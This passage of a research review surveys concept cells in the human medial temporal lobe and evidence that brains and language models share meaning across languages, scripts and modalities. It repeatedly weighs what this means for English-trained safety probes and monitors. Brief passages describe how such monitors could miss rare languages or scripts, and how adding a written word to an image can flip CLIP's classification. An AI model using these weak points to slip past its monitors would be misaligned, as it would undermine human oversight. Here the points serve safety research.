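None of these studies shows what individual neurons do. Recordings from single neurons in the human anterior temporal lobe are scarce, so the evidence comes mainly from the neighbouring medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus and the amygdala and has a different role. In the 1950s, surgeons removed much of this region on both sides of the brain in a patient known as H.M., who afterwards could not form new memories. He still did about as well as other people on tests of general knowledge and meaning, and researchers later attributed some subtle deficits to damage that reached the anterior temporal lobe. Neurons in the medial temporal lobe may therefore respond to concepts without being necessary for understanding them.

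Surgeons place electrodes in the medial temporal lobe to find the source of seizures in patients whom drugs don't help. Fine wires that stick out of the electrode tips can record individual neurons. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes a half-hour screening session in which the patient sees about 100 pictures in shuffled order, six times each, for one second at a time. The researchers choose pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals, relatives and friends to suit the patient, because neurons in this region respond more to things that matter to the person. After each picture, the patient presses a key to say whether it showed a person, which keeps them paying attention.

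In later sessions of their 2005 experiment, Quian Quiroga and colleagues took each person whose picture had made a neuron respond during screening and showed the patient other pictures of that person. Many of these neurons responded to the new pictures and even to the person's written name. The best known responded to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. In 2009 the same group added names spoken by a synthetic voice and found neurons that responded to the person's name and not to others. These neurons, called concept cells, are strong evidence for the weakest sense of sharing, in which the same unit responds to both inputs, because a face and the sound of a name have no physical features in common.

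How common such cells are depends on how researchers count them. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients. A little over half were single neurons, and the rest were multi-units, mixtures of several neurons that the software could not separate. They chose up to 12 pictures that had produced responses in a morning screening, then showed the patients these pictures and the matching written names that evening. Of the 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, 86 also responded to its name.

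| Region | Units selective for one picture | Also responded to the written name | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 98 | 31 | 32% |
| Amygdala | 93 | 40 | 43% |
| Parahippocampal cortex | 123 | 15 | 12% |
| All | 314 | 86 | 27% |

Nearly three quarters of the selective units did not pass the test of responding to both the picture and the written name. Some of these may have responded to both, but too weakly to count. A multi-unit could also pass wrongly if one of its neurons responded to the picture and another to the name. This probably didn't happen often, because neighbouring neurons in this region usually respond to unrelated things.

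The patients then learned a short story that linked their pictures, and recalled its contents in order. In the hippocampus and amygdala, concept cells fired more in the five seconds before their picture reappeared as feedback. Nothing relevant was on the screen then, so the cells were responding to a memory. The parahippocampal cells, few of which had responded to names, showed no such increase. Cells representing items from the story also became active together again during deep sleep, but not in the story's order. Niediek and colleagues had measured the responses to pictures and names before the patients knew the story, so learning it can't have created those responses.

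Some researchers have proposed that some of these cells represent visual features rather than concepts. These "feature neurons" would respond to several faces because the faces look alike. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the experiment behind this proposal showed each picture only once and counted fairly weak responses, so many could be false positives. They add that responses came about 438 milliseconds after the picture, too late for visual processing alone. Quian Quiroga led the original work and has a stake in the answer, but the timing argument is reasonable. Visual similarity also can't explain responses to written or spoken names, though it could still explain cells that respond only to pictures, which were the majority in the sleep study.

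A concept cell can still respond to more than one thing. One cell described in the review fired for photographs of the actor Mr. T and for his written name, but also for Dolph Lundgren. Both men acted in *Rocky* films, yet the cell did not respond to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. According to the review, this suggests a personal association between two people rather than a category such as "*Rocky* characters". In other experiments, patients learned new pairings, and a cell that originally responded to one member of a pair soon responded to the other as well.

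### Smells, pictures and stories

Until recently, the evidence for concept cells covered only sight and hearing. Kehl, Mackay and colleagues (2024), in *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain*, recorded 2,416 units in 17 patients who smelled 15 odours, such as orange, liquorice and fish, eight times each. In most sessions the patients also looked at pictures of the matching objects. Of the 1,856 units recorded in both tasks, 321 responded differently to different odours and 185 to different pictures. Sixty-six units did both, about twice the 32 expected by chance.

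This overlap alone is little evidence of shared meaning, since a neuron could prefer the smell of fish and the picture of an orange. Kehl and colleagues trained a decoder to identify odours from the activity of many neurons and tested it on responses to pictures, then did the reverse. This is the same kind of test as training a monitor on one modality and using it on another, so it bears on whether the two modalities share directions. In the amygdala, the decoder worked above chance both ways, though only narrowly when trained on odours. In the piriform cortex, the main brain area for smell, it worked only one way. In the hippocampus, it did not work reliably either way, even though decoders trained and tested on odours alone succeeded there.

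A few cells behaved much like concept cells. One in the amygdala responded to the smell of banana, a picture of a banana and the written word, although it also responded to the smells of orange and anise. A cell in the piriform cortex responded to liquorice as a smell, a picture and a word, and also to the smell of anise, a common ingredient in liquorice sweets.

Kehl and colleagues acknowledge that patients who saw a banana may have imagined its smell. A smell code that a picture reactivates would not be amodal. Barsalou raised the same objection to experiments with words and pictures. Transfer could also then depend on what the person imagines.

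The recordings also give different results on how much context matters. Rey and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses in the medial temporal lobe*, told patients two different stories involving the same person or landmark. Nearly all the neurons that responded to that person or landmark responded the same way in both. This fits the sleep study, where the cells' reactivation reflected the contents of the story but not its sequence.

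Katlowitz, Belanger and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic contextualization in the human hippocampus*, found that the response to a word in running speech also reflects the words before it. This is compatible with the stable responses of concept cells, because a famous person is the same person in every story, while the meaning of a word such as "bank" depends on the sentence. Concept cells are also a small, specially selected group, and most hippocampal neurons may behave differently. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the stable responses to celebrities as typical of concepts in general.

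### What researchers can sample

Everyone in these experiments has epilepsy severe enough to require electrodes inside the brain. Doctors place the electrodes to find seizures, so researchers can't choose to record from the proposed hub. Many of the sites turn out to be healthy tissue, but the patients take medication, and long-standing seizures may have changed their brains. The sleep and odour experiments each had seventeen patients, which is a large group for this field.

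The recording method favours some neurons over others. Rey and colleagues describe a wire that picked up 17,439 electrical pulses in 16 minutes. About 1% came from a neuron that responded selectively to the Taj Mahal, and the researchers could see its response only after software separated its pulses from the rest. Very quiet neurons may escape detection. At the same time, researchers look for selective cells and test those further, so published examples are more selective than a random sample would be.

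The small number of pictures is a more basic problem, because it makes cells look more selective than they are. In the sleep study, 25 of the 339 units that responded to any picture responded to more than one, or about 7%. Suppose a cell responds to one in every 150 things that a person knows. If it responds to one of 12 pictures, the chance that it also responds to any of the other 11 is

1 − (149/150)¹¹ ≈ 0.07

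which is about what Niediek and colleagues observed. But for someone who knows 10,000 people, places and objects, such a cell would respond to around 67 of them. This is only rough arithmetic, since the pictures were not a random selection and some stories had as few as six. It shows that "responds to exactly one picture" is compatible with responding to dozens of things outside the experiment. A brain area that read a single cell could not then tell which of them was present, and would have to combine many cells.

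Using so few pictures can also lead researchers to miss concept cells, because a cell that responds to nothing in the session might respond strongly to a person who wasn't in the pictures. The 86 concept cells were about 6% of all recorded units, but the true share could be well above that.

### Two languages in the hippocampus

A monitor has to work across languages as well as across pictures and names. The most direct neuron-level evidence on languages comes from a 2026 *Cell* paper by Yan and colleagues, which Yan (2026) describes for general readers in *The tower that never fell*. The researchers recorded hundreds of neurons in the hippocampus of four patients who had all learned English and Spanish by about the age of five and used both daily. They used standard fine wires in three of the patients and a high-density probe in the fourth.

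Dolan (2026) reports in *Bilingual brains use a shared neural map to translate meaning across languages* that all four patients listened to matched stories and podcasts in both languages for about two hours. The material included science podcasts and parts of the audiobook *Eat, Pray, Love*. Two patients also read out 99 matched short phrases and talked freely with native speakers of each language, for between 32 and 99 minutes.

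The team first looked for neurons that respond the same way to a word and its translation. One such neuron might fire strongly for both "friends" and "amigos" and stay quiet for both "and" and "y". Usually only a few in every hundred neurons behaved like this. The researchers then measured nearly every neuron's tuning in both languages, meaning how its firing depends on the features of a word's meaning. A neuron's tuning in English mostly did not match its tuning in Spanish.

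This is evidence against sharing in the same-unit sense for most of these neurons. However, neurons fire irregularly, so two estimates of a neuron's tuning from separate hours of English would also differ somewhat. Only the mismatch beyond that difference reflects the change of language.

The distances between words, by contrast, were similar in the two languages when the team represented each word as a point in space, based on the activity of all the neurons together. According to Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages*, this remained true when the researchers left out the few neurons that responded alike to translations, so those neurons can't have produced the match by themselves.

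The distances can match even when the neurons don't. An invented example with two neurons, A and B, shows how. The numbers are pulses per second.

| Word | A in English | B in English | A in Spanish | B in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog / perro | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| wolf / lobo | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| bridge / puente | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

In English, neuron A separates the animals from the bridge. In Spanish, it fires as much for the bridge as for the dog, and neuron B separates the animals from the bridge instead. Yet the dog is a distance of 1 from the wolf and 3 from the bridge in both languages, because the Spanish points are the English ones rotated by 90° and shifted. Both neurons are active in both languages, but a cell that received input only from neuron A could detect animals in English and not in Spanish.

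The real recordings had this structure, with many more neurons. Yan reports that nearly the same neurons contributed to both arrangements, to nearly the same degree, but that each language used them along different directions, which the paper calls readout axes. Sameer Sheth, one of the senior researchers, compares this to playing a song in another key. Changing key does preserve the relations between notes, but the comparison could wrongly suggest that each language has its own neurons, since each key has some notes of its own.

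The researchers also tested the rotation on new words, much as Murphy and Brostow did with language models. They fitted it on a group of related words and used it to predict the response to the Spanish translation of a word they had left out. The prediction worked, which is stronger evidence of shared geometry than broadly similar distances would be. However, the distinct axes are evidence against shared directions in the hippocampus.

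Yan suggests that different axes stop the languages from interfering with each other, so that hearing "gato" doesn't make a bilingual person say "cat". This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. A test could, for example, check whether people mix up their languages more often when the axes are closer together. The recordings also don't show that later brain areas use the two representations in the same way, since nobody changed the activity to see what would happen.

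The small sample is another reason for caution. One of the four patients was under general anaesthesia and had already had part of the temporal lobe removed, though that patient's data largely agreed with the others'. English and Spanish also share many similar words, such as "universe" and "universo". Neurons that respond partly to how words sound would respond similarly to both words in such pairs, whatever they mean.

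That is a real possibility in other areas. In *Shared and language-specific phonological processing in the human temporal lobe*, researchers recorded activity from the surface of the brain in eight people fluent in both Spanish and English. At 64 of 67 electrode sites, the responses to speech sounds were significantly correlated between the languages. Most of the sites were in an area that processes speech, so the shared responses were largely to sound.

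### The comparison with multilingual BERT

Yan and colleagues also compared the neurons with multilingual BERT (mBERT), a small language model that Google released in 2018. It was trained to fill in missing words in text from about a hundred languages and is far less capable than current assistants. The researchers compared the distances between mBERT's activations for words in context with the distances between neural responses. The two patterns of distances were similar in both languages.

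*Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations*, the preprint of the paper, reports that mBERT also resembles the hippocampus in having a shared geometry with distinct readout axes. If so, a linear detector trained on mBERT's English activations could have the same problem as a cell reading only neuron A. But Yan found that the model relied more on spelling, so its representations of "universe" and "universo" were close partly because the words look alike, while the hippocampus seemed to depend more on meaning.

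Benjamin Hayden, the other senior researcher, suggests that brains and language models may be arriving at similar solutions, but data from one small model and four people aren't enough to establish that. Part of the agreement could also arise because words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts, both in the model's training text and in the podcasts the patients heard.

### Other evidence on bilingual brains

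The finding that single neurons respond differently in different languages has some earlier support. Ojemann (2013), in *Human Temporal Cortical Single Neuron Activity during Language*, reviewed recordings from the temporal cortex of patients awake during epilepsy surgery and concluded that individual neurons take part in different networks when people name things in different languages. These neurons were outside the hippocampus, so the differences Yan reports may not be limited to that region.

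Brain scans extend the evidence to less closely related languages. Gallant Lab's *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations* (2026) summarises an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who scanned English–Chinese bilinguals while they read stories in each language. Their brains represented meanings in largely the same way in both languages, with finer differences that varied systematically by language. Similar spelling can't explain much of this agreement, because English and Chinese use unrelated scripts.

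Brain scans tend to show more sharing between languages than recordings of single neurons. The earlier cortical study found that both directions and distances were similar across languages, whereas in the hippocampus only the distances were. The difference between the brain areas may be real, but the scale of measurement could also explain part of the gap, since a scanner averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons in each small cube of tissue. If neurons within a cube exchange roles between English and Spanish, as A and B do in the example, their average activity may change little, and the scan will show a shared direction that the individual neurons don't have.

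## Shared concepts across languages in language models

Researchers can record every activation in an open language model as it processes thousands of translated sentences, then change some of those activations and observe how the output changes. Neuroscientists recording from the hippocampus could not do either. Researchers can therefore test whether a model represents two languages using the same directions in its activations, and whether later layers use those directions in the same way for both languages.

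### The semantic hub hypothesis

Wu and colleagues' hypothesis, named after the hub-and-spoke theory of the brain, is that inputs with similar meanings have similar activations in a model's middle layers, whatever the language. A model could instead keep each language in its own region of activation space and process it separately. The researchers also propose that the shared space is easiest to read in the language that dominates the training text, usually English.

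They state each claim as an inequality. In the first, h is the activation at the last token of a sentence, in a given layer, and sim is the cosine similarity:

sim(h(English sentence), h(its Chinese translation)) > sim(h(English sentence), h(unrelated Chinese sentence))

The test is a comparison because a single cosine means little in a space with thousands of dimensions. The second inequality concerns the next word. For a Chinese opening that should continue with the word for "write", it is

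sim(h(opening), e("write" in English)) > sim(h(opening), e("write" in Chinese))

where e is a word's row in the output matrix. If sim is the dot product, this amounts to asking whether the logit lens gives the English word a higher probability than the Chinese one.

The first test used 5,260 professionally translated English–Chinese sentence pairs and four models with seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Llama-2 and Llama-3 learned mostly from English, Baichuan-2 mostly from Chinese, and BLOOM from a fairly balanced mix. In all four, the internal representations of a sentence and its translation were more alike than those of unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers.

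In the second test, Llama-3 processed the openings of 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia passages. From layer 17 until layer 31, near the end of the model, the lens favoured the English translation of the next word over the Chinese word. By contrast, when Baichuan-2 processed English, its middle layers were closer to Chinese. The dominant language in the lens therefore seems to depend on the training text rather than on anything special about English.

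The first inequality is easier to satisfy than it looks. In this invented example, each activation has three entries, from which the average over all sentences has been subtracted. The first two entries represent meaning, and the third is 2 for English and −2 for Chinese.

| Sentence | Activation | Cosine with the English sentence about dogs |
|---|---|---|
| English, about dogs | (1, 0, 2) | 1 |
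| Its Chinese translation | (1, 0, −2) | −0.6 |
| Chinese, about bridges | (0, 1, −2) | −0.8 |
| English, about bridges | (0, 1, 2) | 0.8 |

The inequality holds, because −0.6 is greater than −0.8. But the English sentence about dogs is far closer to an English sentence about bridges than to its own translation. The test leaves out that comparison, so a model can pass even if its activations have a large component that depends on the language. That component would not affect a probe with weights (1, 0, 0), but a probe that also gave some weight to the third entry would score every Chinese prompt differently from its English counterpart.

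### Arithmetic, code and steering

The same tests work beyond natural languages. Wu and colleagues compared sums in numerals, such as "5+3", with sums in words. Exact translations had similar activations, but this could be because "5" and "five" start from similar vectors. The activations for "5+3" were also closer to those for "two plus six" than to those for sums with a different value. These two expressions have no number in common, so the activations must contain some information about the result.

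One test on code used 6,923 commas inside Python lists. English sentences often continue a list with "and", and Llama-2's middle layers gave "and" a higher probability than the token that actually came next. The final layers switched to the correct code. The words "or" and "not" were less probable than "and", so this wasn't just a preference for short English words.

They then changed activations to test whether the model uses the shared space. They subtracted the activation for the English word "Bad" from the one for "Good" and added the difference to Llama-3's activations while it continued 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese openings. This shifted the sentiment of the continuations about as well as using the Spanish or Chinese words did. Adding the difference between the activations for "start" and "end" turned up to 67% of 159 one-argument calls to Python's "range" function into two-argument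 calls. Similar interventions worked on images and sounds.

The arithmetic intervention had the highest success rate, but it is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues used English number words to push the model towards "2" instead of "3" after "4=1+". At the best strength, the model wrote "2" and then "+1" in more than 90% of cases, which made the equation true. They interpret this as a change to the model's reasoning. But any model that can add might well continue with "+1" after "4=1+2", whatever caused the "2".

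The sentiment result is better evidence that English and Spanish share a direction and that later layers use it in the same way for both. However, good versus bad is a very broad contrast, and both languages have plenty of training text.

### The opposite of "small"

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced, step by step, a computation shared across languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model from October 2024. The model completed the sentence "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese.

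To trace the computation, the researchers built a substitute for the small networks in the model's layers out of 30 million features, many of which people can label. For each prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the next word. They then removed the weak links and grouped features with related meanings. Because the substitute reproduces the real model imperfectly, the resulting diagram is a hypothesis, which they tested by changing features in the real model.

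In all three languages, features for small size were active on "small", "petit" or "小". At the last token, features for "opposite" were active. These changed what the model's attention carried over from the earlier words, so that the smallness features activated features that promote words for "large". Separate features detected the prompt's language from cues such as the opening quotation mark and determined whether the answer was in English, French or Chinese.

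The operation (opposite), the operand (small) and the language can each be changed without disturbing the other two:

| Part changed | Features removed | Features put in | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | "opposite" | "synonym", from an English prompt | a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | small size | heat, from an English prompt about "hot" | the opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
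| Language | cues for the prompt's language | cues for another language | a word for "large" in the new language |

The first two swaps are direct evidence that the model uses the same features across languages, because features found with an English prompt had the intended effect in French and Chinese. Changing the operation, however, required unnaturally strong activation. The researchers set the synonym features to six times their usual activation, although about four times was enough to change the answer in each language.

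The sharing was also incomplete. Of 27 features in the groups labelled multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 mattered enough to appear in all three diagrams. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present the successes. The method also can't explain how the "opposite" features redirect attention, a crucial step here. "Small" has a close equivalent in nearly every language, so it may be a favourable case for finding shared concepts.

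### Counting shared features

To find out how common such features are, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each layer, they recorded which features were active anywhere in each version and computed

overlap = features active in both versions / features active in either version

If two versions each activate 100 features and have 60 in common, the overlap is 60/140, or about 0.43. Some features are active in almost any text, so the researchers also measured the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Only overlap above this baseline is evidence of shared meaning.

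Features near the beginning and end of the model were highly language-specific, while those in the middle were more often shared between languages. Anthropic reports that the proportion of shared features was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The increase was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese. Similar spelling can't explain the increase for these pairs, because the languages in each pair don't share a script.

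Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in a follow-up in *Circuits Updates* that they present as preliminary, noticed that the overlap grows with the length of the text. Longer texts might simply collect more accidental activations, so they compared single sentences of similar length from English and French versions of the same paragraph. The last sentences shared more features than the first sentences did, while in unrelated paragraphs the last sentences shared fewer. They conclude that the model builds a fuller representation of the meaning as it gets more context. If so, the model's representation of a one-line request may be less language-independent than its representation of a long conversation.

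The measure counts every feature equally, regardless of how active it is. For a monitor, a feature for dangerous chemistry matters far more than one for a list of dates, but losing either lowers the overlap by the same amount. The average overlap can therefore be high even if the few features a particular monitor depends on aren't shared.

### Shared grammatical features

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, examined which shared features a probe relies on. They studied grammatical concepts such as number, gender and tense, for which a public collection of texts has labels in many languages. They used 23 languages and two eight-billion-parameter models: Llama-3, whose training text is more than 90% English, and Aya-23, built for those 23 languages.

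Researchers trained a linear probe on a middle layer for each concept and language, then used a sparse autoencoder to find the 32 features with the most influence on each probe. The overlap between languages, measured as shared features divided by all distinct features, reached 50% for some concepts. For two languages, that would mean about 21 of the 32 features in common. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 of the studied languages that mark grammatical gender.

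The causal test was to remove features and see whether the probes still worked. Removing the features that mattered in at least two languages lowered the Llama-3 probes' average accuracy to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so the probes depended heavily on a fairly small set of features common to many languages. This is encouraging for transfer between languages, but each probe was trained and tested in its own language, so the experiment doesn't measure how well an English probe works in Hebrew.

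Brinkmann and colleagues also changed one feature at a time while a model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often turned a singular into a plural or the present tense into the past, and seldom affected other grammatical properties. For some concepts, changing a single feature wasn't enough, and how strongly a feature had to be changed varied by language. Some features with a large effect on a probe had little effect on the translation. Similarly, a model can recognise a harmful prompt without refusing it.

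The overlap was about the same in the two models, so a balanced training mix doesn't seem necessary for shared grammar. But the overlap may be smaller than it looks, because the autoencoders learned mostly from English text. They reconstructed other languages well but may lack features specific to those languages.

### Whether models think in English

The idea that models think in English comes largely from the logit lens. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied it to Llama-2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. They wrote prompts with one obvious next word, such as a request for the Chinese translation of the French "fleur". In the first 40 of the largest version's 80 layers, the lens showed nothing sensible. It favoured the English "flower" in the next 30 layers and the correct Chinese word in the last ten.

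Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model's middle layers represent concepts, and that these lie closer to English words because the model was trained on so much English. On this view, English is a pivot for meaning, but the model doesn't literally translate into English and then out of it. They reject literal translation because the lens shows only the part of an activation that points towards output words, and that part was small until about layer 70. The activations were about 20% as close to the words' directions as those directions are to one another. The rest of each activation could represent context, the target language or the concept itself.

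In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) make the stronger argument that models rely on English internally even when writing in other languages. They had four open models write sentences in several languages and checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared in the logit lens before the word itself. In Mandarin, this happened for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, the model with the most multilingual training. In Aya and Llama, it happened much more often for nouns and verbs than for grammatical words such as "the".

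They also found that vectors made from English sentences steered text in other languages better than vectors made from those languages. They argue that if the space were universal, all the vectors should work about equally well. But if a model works best in English, its activations for English sentences may be less noisy, which would make the English vectors better estimates even if the true direction is the same in every language. The paper's measurements partly support this explanation. Vectors for the same concept from different languages had fairly high cosine similarity, and some of the remaining difference came from a component that marks the language.

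The circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku may reconcile these findings. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model's middle layers use multilingual features but that English is the default output. The shared "say large" features often have stronger direct links to English words than to words in other languages. Words in other languages depend more on language-specific features. The logit lens relies on these direct links, so it would show English words even if the underlying features were not specific to any language.

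BLOOM is a useful check because it has no dominant language. Wu and colleagues found that its middle layers still represented translations more similarly than unrelated sentences, but the lens showed no clear language in those layers. The nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning. So a model can represent translations similarly without using English as a pivot. But BLOOM is also an older and weaker model. It did little better than chance in Wu and colleagues' test of matching sentences to formal descriptions of who did what to whom, while the other models succeeded. Its shared space may therefore contain less of the meaning.

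Newer experiments show that the apparent pivot varies between models. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compares several ways of estimating a model's internal language. For a given model and method, the results changed little between subjects such as science and the arts, but the pattern across layers could differ greatly between models. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports that Qwen-3 shifted towards English in earlier layers than two reasoning models with extra training in Japanese did.

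The text that models produce is another source of evidence. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studies agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, and finds that they often translate a task into English and plan in English. Removing the translation tool made behaviour less consistent across languages in the three of four models that relied on it heavily. More than 99% of the time, two models did not follow instructions about which language to reason in. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025), by contrast, reports that GPT and Gemini models answered factual questions better in the original language than in English translation, and calls models "locally monolingual". Neither finding settles how the middle layers represent concepts, because an agent can write its plan in English while computing with language-neutral features, and answers can be worse in English because the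 translation lost information.

### Language and script in the middle layers

The middle layers are not fully language-independent, because it is easy to tell from them which language a sentence is in. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French, and averaged the activations of Llama 3.2 1B over all the tokens in each sentence. They then checked which language's average each sentence was closest to. Even in the middle layer, at least 98% of the sentences were closest to their own language's average, despite the similarity of Spanish and Portuguese. In a further experiment with more than 200 languages, language identity was recoverable throughout the model.

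This doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues, because sentences can group by language while translations still pass the hub test, as in the invented example with dogs and bridges. The two experiments also measure different things. Martins and Dunn average over every token, including grammatical words that differ between languages, while Wu and colleagues use only the last token. Martins and Dunn also standardise the activations, which removes what all sentences have in common. A model with one billion parameters may also separate languages more than larger models do.

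A text's script can matter as much as its language. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) searched four models for neurons and autoencoder features that are active mainly in one language or a few. They then converted Hindi, Chinese and other languages into Latin letters and repeated the search. The units they found for the converted text mostly differed from those for the original script, with an overlap typically below 0.3, and the overlap with English was close to zero. Scrambling the word order changed the units much less, with overlaps often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts.

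The split remained in models with eight and nine billion parameters, which could translate the converted text fairly well, so a failure to understand the text doesn't fully explain the split. But the search selects units that respond more strongly to particular languages, so it would never select a feature for "dog" that is active in every language. The experiment shows that the units marking a language depend heavily on its script, but it doesn't show how much the features for concepts do.

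Serbian allows a more direct test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, with an almost exact letter-for-letter conversion. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, used Lindsey and colleagues' overlap measure to compare all the features active at the last token in five Gemma models. The two scripts share no tokens in the tokenizer.

| Sentences compared | Average overlap |
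|---|---|
| Same sentence in Latin and Cyrillic | 0.58 |
| Sentence and its paraphrase, same language and script | 0.54 |
| Sentence in one script, paraphrase in the other | 0.47 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences, one in each script | 0.28 |
| Unrelated sentences in Serbian and English | 0.19 |

Changing the script altered the active features slightly less than rewording the sentence did. Larger models also separated meaning from script better. From the smallest model (270 million parameters) to the largest (27 billion), the feature overlap between the two scripts rose from 0.50 to 0.65 for identical sentences and fell from about 0.42 to 0.21 for unrelated ones.

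Karne used only 30 sets of sentences, and Serbian is an unusually easy case, since both scripts are in everyday use and the training text presumably contains plenty of both. Automatically romanised Hindi is probably much rarer, and it may differ from the romanised Hindi people type on their phones. The two experiments are still consistent if an activation combines features for meaning, many of which stay the same when the script changes, with features for language and script, which don't. A probe trained only on Hindi in its usual script could give weight to both kinds.

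The script may matter again near the output. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) applies the logit lens to the last ten layers and finds fragments of words in Latin letters. It treats these fragments as something an observer can decode, not as proof that the model uses them.

Greater similarity to English isn't always an advantage for the model either. Pokharel, Agrawal and Nagar (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models*, slightly weakened the neurons that several languages share and changed the strength of the language-specific ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy at choosing the right story ending rose from 71% to 78% in Swahili and from 70% to 75% in Basque. On two other tasks, the same method generally made activations in other languages less similar to English ones. Nobody has tested how such a change affects a monitor, but it could improve a model's Swahili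 while making a probe trained on English less reliable.

### Languages with little training text

Most of these experiments use French, Spanish or Chinese, but safety teams worry more about rarer languages. There is some reason to expect shared structure in those languages too. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares small models that were each trained on a single language. The English model's pattern of similarities between sentences matched those of the Tagalog, Swahili, Uzbek and Amharic models better than it matched a shuffled version. For the languages where the paper varied the amount of training text, from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, the match was closer with more text. These results are evidence that the models' representations share a geometry, but not that the models use the same directions for the same concepts.

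*When Meanings Meet* (2026) finds that, within a single multilingual model, a shared concept space forms early in training and stays fairly stable afterwards. How well a language fits into this space depends on its similarity to the other languages and on the training mix. Fairly small amounts of good text translated into many languages improved the fit more than text paired only with English. Developers may therefore be able to get rare languages to share more concepts with English without collecting huge amounts of new text.

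Results for low-resource languages are less reassuring. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) compares 30 languages, including Yoruba, in nine open models and reports geometric deficiencies in the low-resource ones. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports an extreme case where a model usually identified the language correctly, but steering it towards a sentiment changed the results by only 0.3 percentage points. The paper attributes this to features for meaning that were too weak for the steering vector to act on. In Hausa, which Gemma-3 handles better, the gain was 4.3 points. A model can thus recognise a language without having a usable direction for a concept in that language.

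Rare languages may also share more with one another than with English. Said and Shock found that the direction separating African from Western content in Swahili was far from the English one, but that the directions for the African languages were relatively well aligned with one another. They call this a "regional semantic hub", but stress that it concerns one contrast in one model and doesn't establish a general semantic space for African languages. If the same were true of harmful content, a few labelled examples in Hausa could improve a monitor for Yoruba more than a much larger number in English.

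Evidence on the largest models is also limited. Karne's comparison stops at 27 billion parameters, and Said and Shock used a model with 31 billion. Claude 3.5 Haiku is the only commercial assistant whose internal features these experiments examined, and Anthropic has released several generations of models since. The overlap between languages grew with model size in both Anthropic's models and Gemma, so current assistants may well share more across languages than the models tested. But the published measurements don't show whether that growth extends to languages like Amharic.

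## Shared concepts across text, images and sound in models

A model receives English and Chinese sentences alike as text tokens, but it receives a photograph of a dog as patches of colour and a bark as slices of sound. Neither resembles the letters of the word "dog", so any similarity between the activations for the photograph, the bark and the word has to come from training. Researchers have looked for this similarity in single neurons, in autoencoder features and in the distances between whole activations.

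### Neurons that link pictures and words

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one network for images and another for text. Its training pulls the output for each image towards the output for its caption and away from the outputs for other captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined single neurons in the image network. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes one that responds to a spider, to a picture of the word "spider", and to the comic-book hero Spider-Man, in costume or drawn. Bau Lab's course page *Neuron Interpretation* traces the idea to the 2005 recordings of concept cells, one of which responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

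The comparison with concept cells is fair, but every input to the Spider-Man neuron was an image, including the written word. The neuron therefore connects photographs with images of writing, not with text tokens, the form in which a chatbot receives most requests. CLIP's training also rewarded matching images with captions, so some sharing was to be expected.

Goh and colleagues also found that CLIP uses the writing in a picture to classify it, so an attacker can change the classification by adding a word. A neuron that responds to written words could help a monitor catch a harmful request written in a photo, but it could also lead the monitor to flag a harmless sign or book cover.

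Such encoders still matter because developers attach them to language models. LLaVA, for instance, uses CLIP's image encoder. *SAVERA* (2026) reports that Pach and colleagues found that changing features inside an image encoder can alter what the attached language model writes.

A cleaner test starts with an image network and a language model that were trained separately. In 1688, William Molyneux asked the philosopher John Locke whether a blind person who gained sight would recognise by eye objects known only by touch. A 2011 experiment found that newly sighted patients couldn't do this at first but learned to within days. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) studied a machine version of the question. It used GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, and BEIT, an image encoder trained only on images. A single linear layer,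 trained on captioned pictures, converted BEIT's output into vectors for GPT-J. GPT-J's weights stayed fixed.

The team first checked whether this layer turned images into words. For 1,000 images, they found the tokens closest to the converted vectors and scored how well those tokens described the image. They scored 19.17, no better than the 19.22 for tokens closest to random vectors, while the model's own captions scored 23.62. So the vectors contained enough information to caption the image, but not in the form of word vectors.

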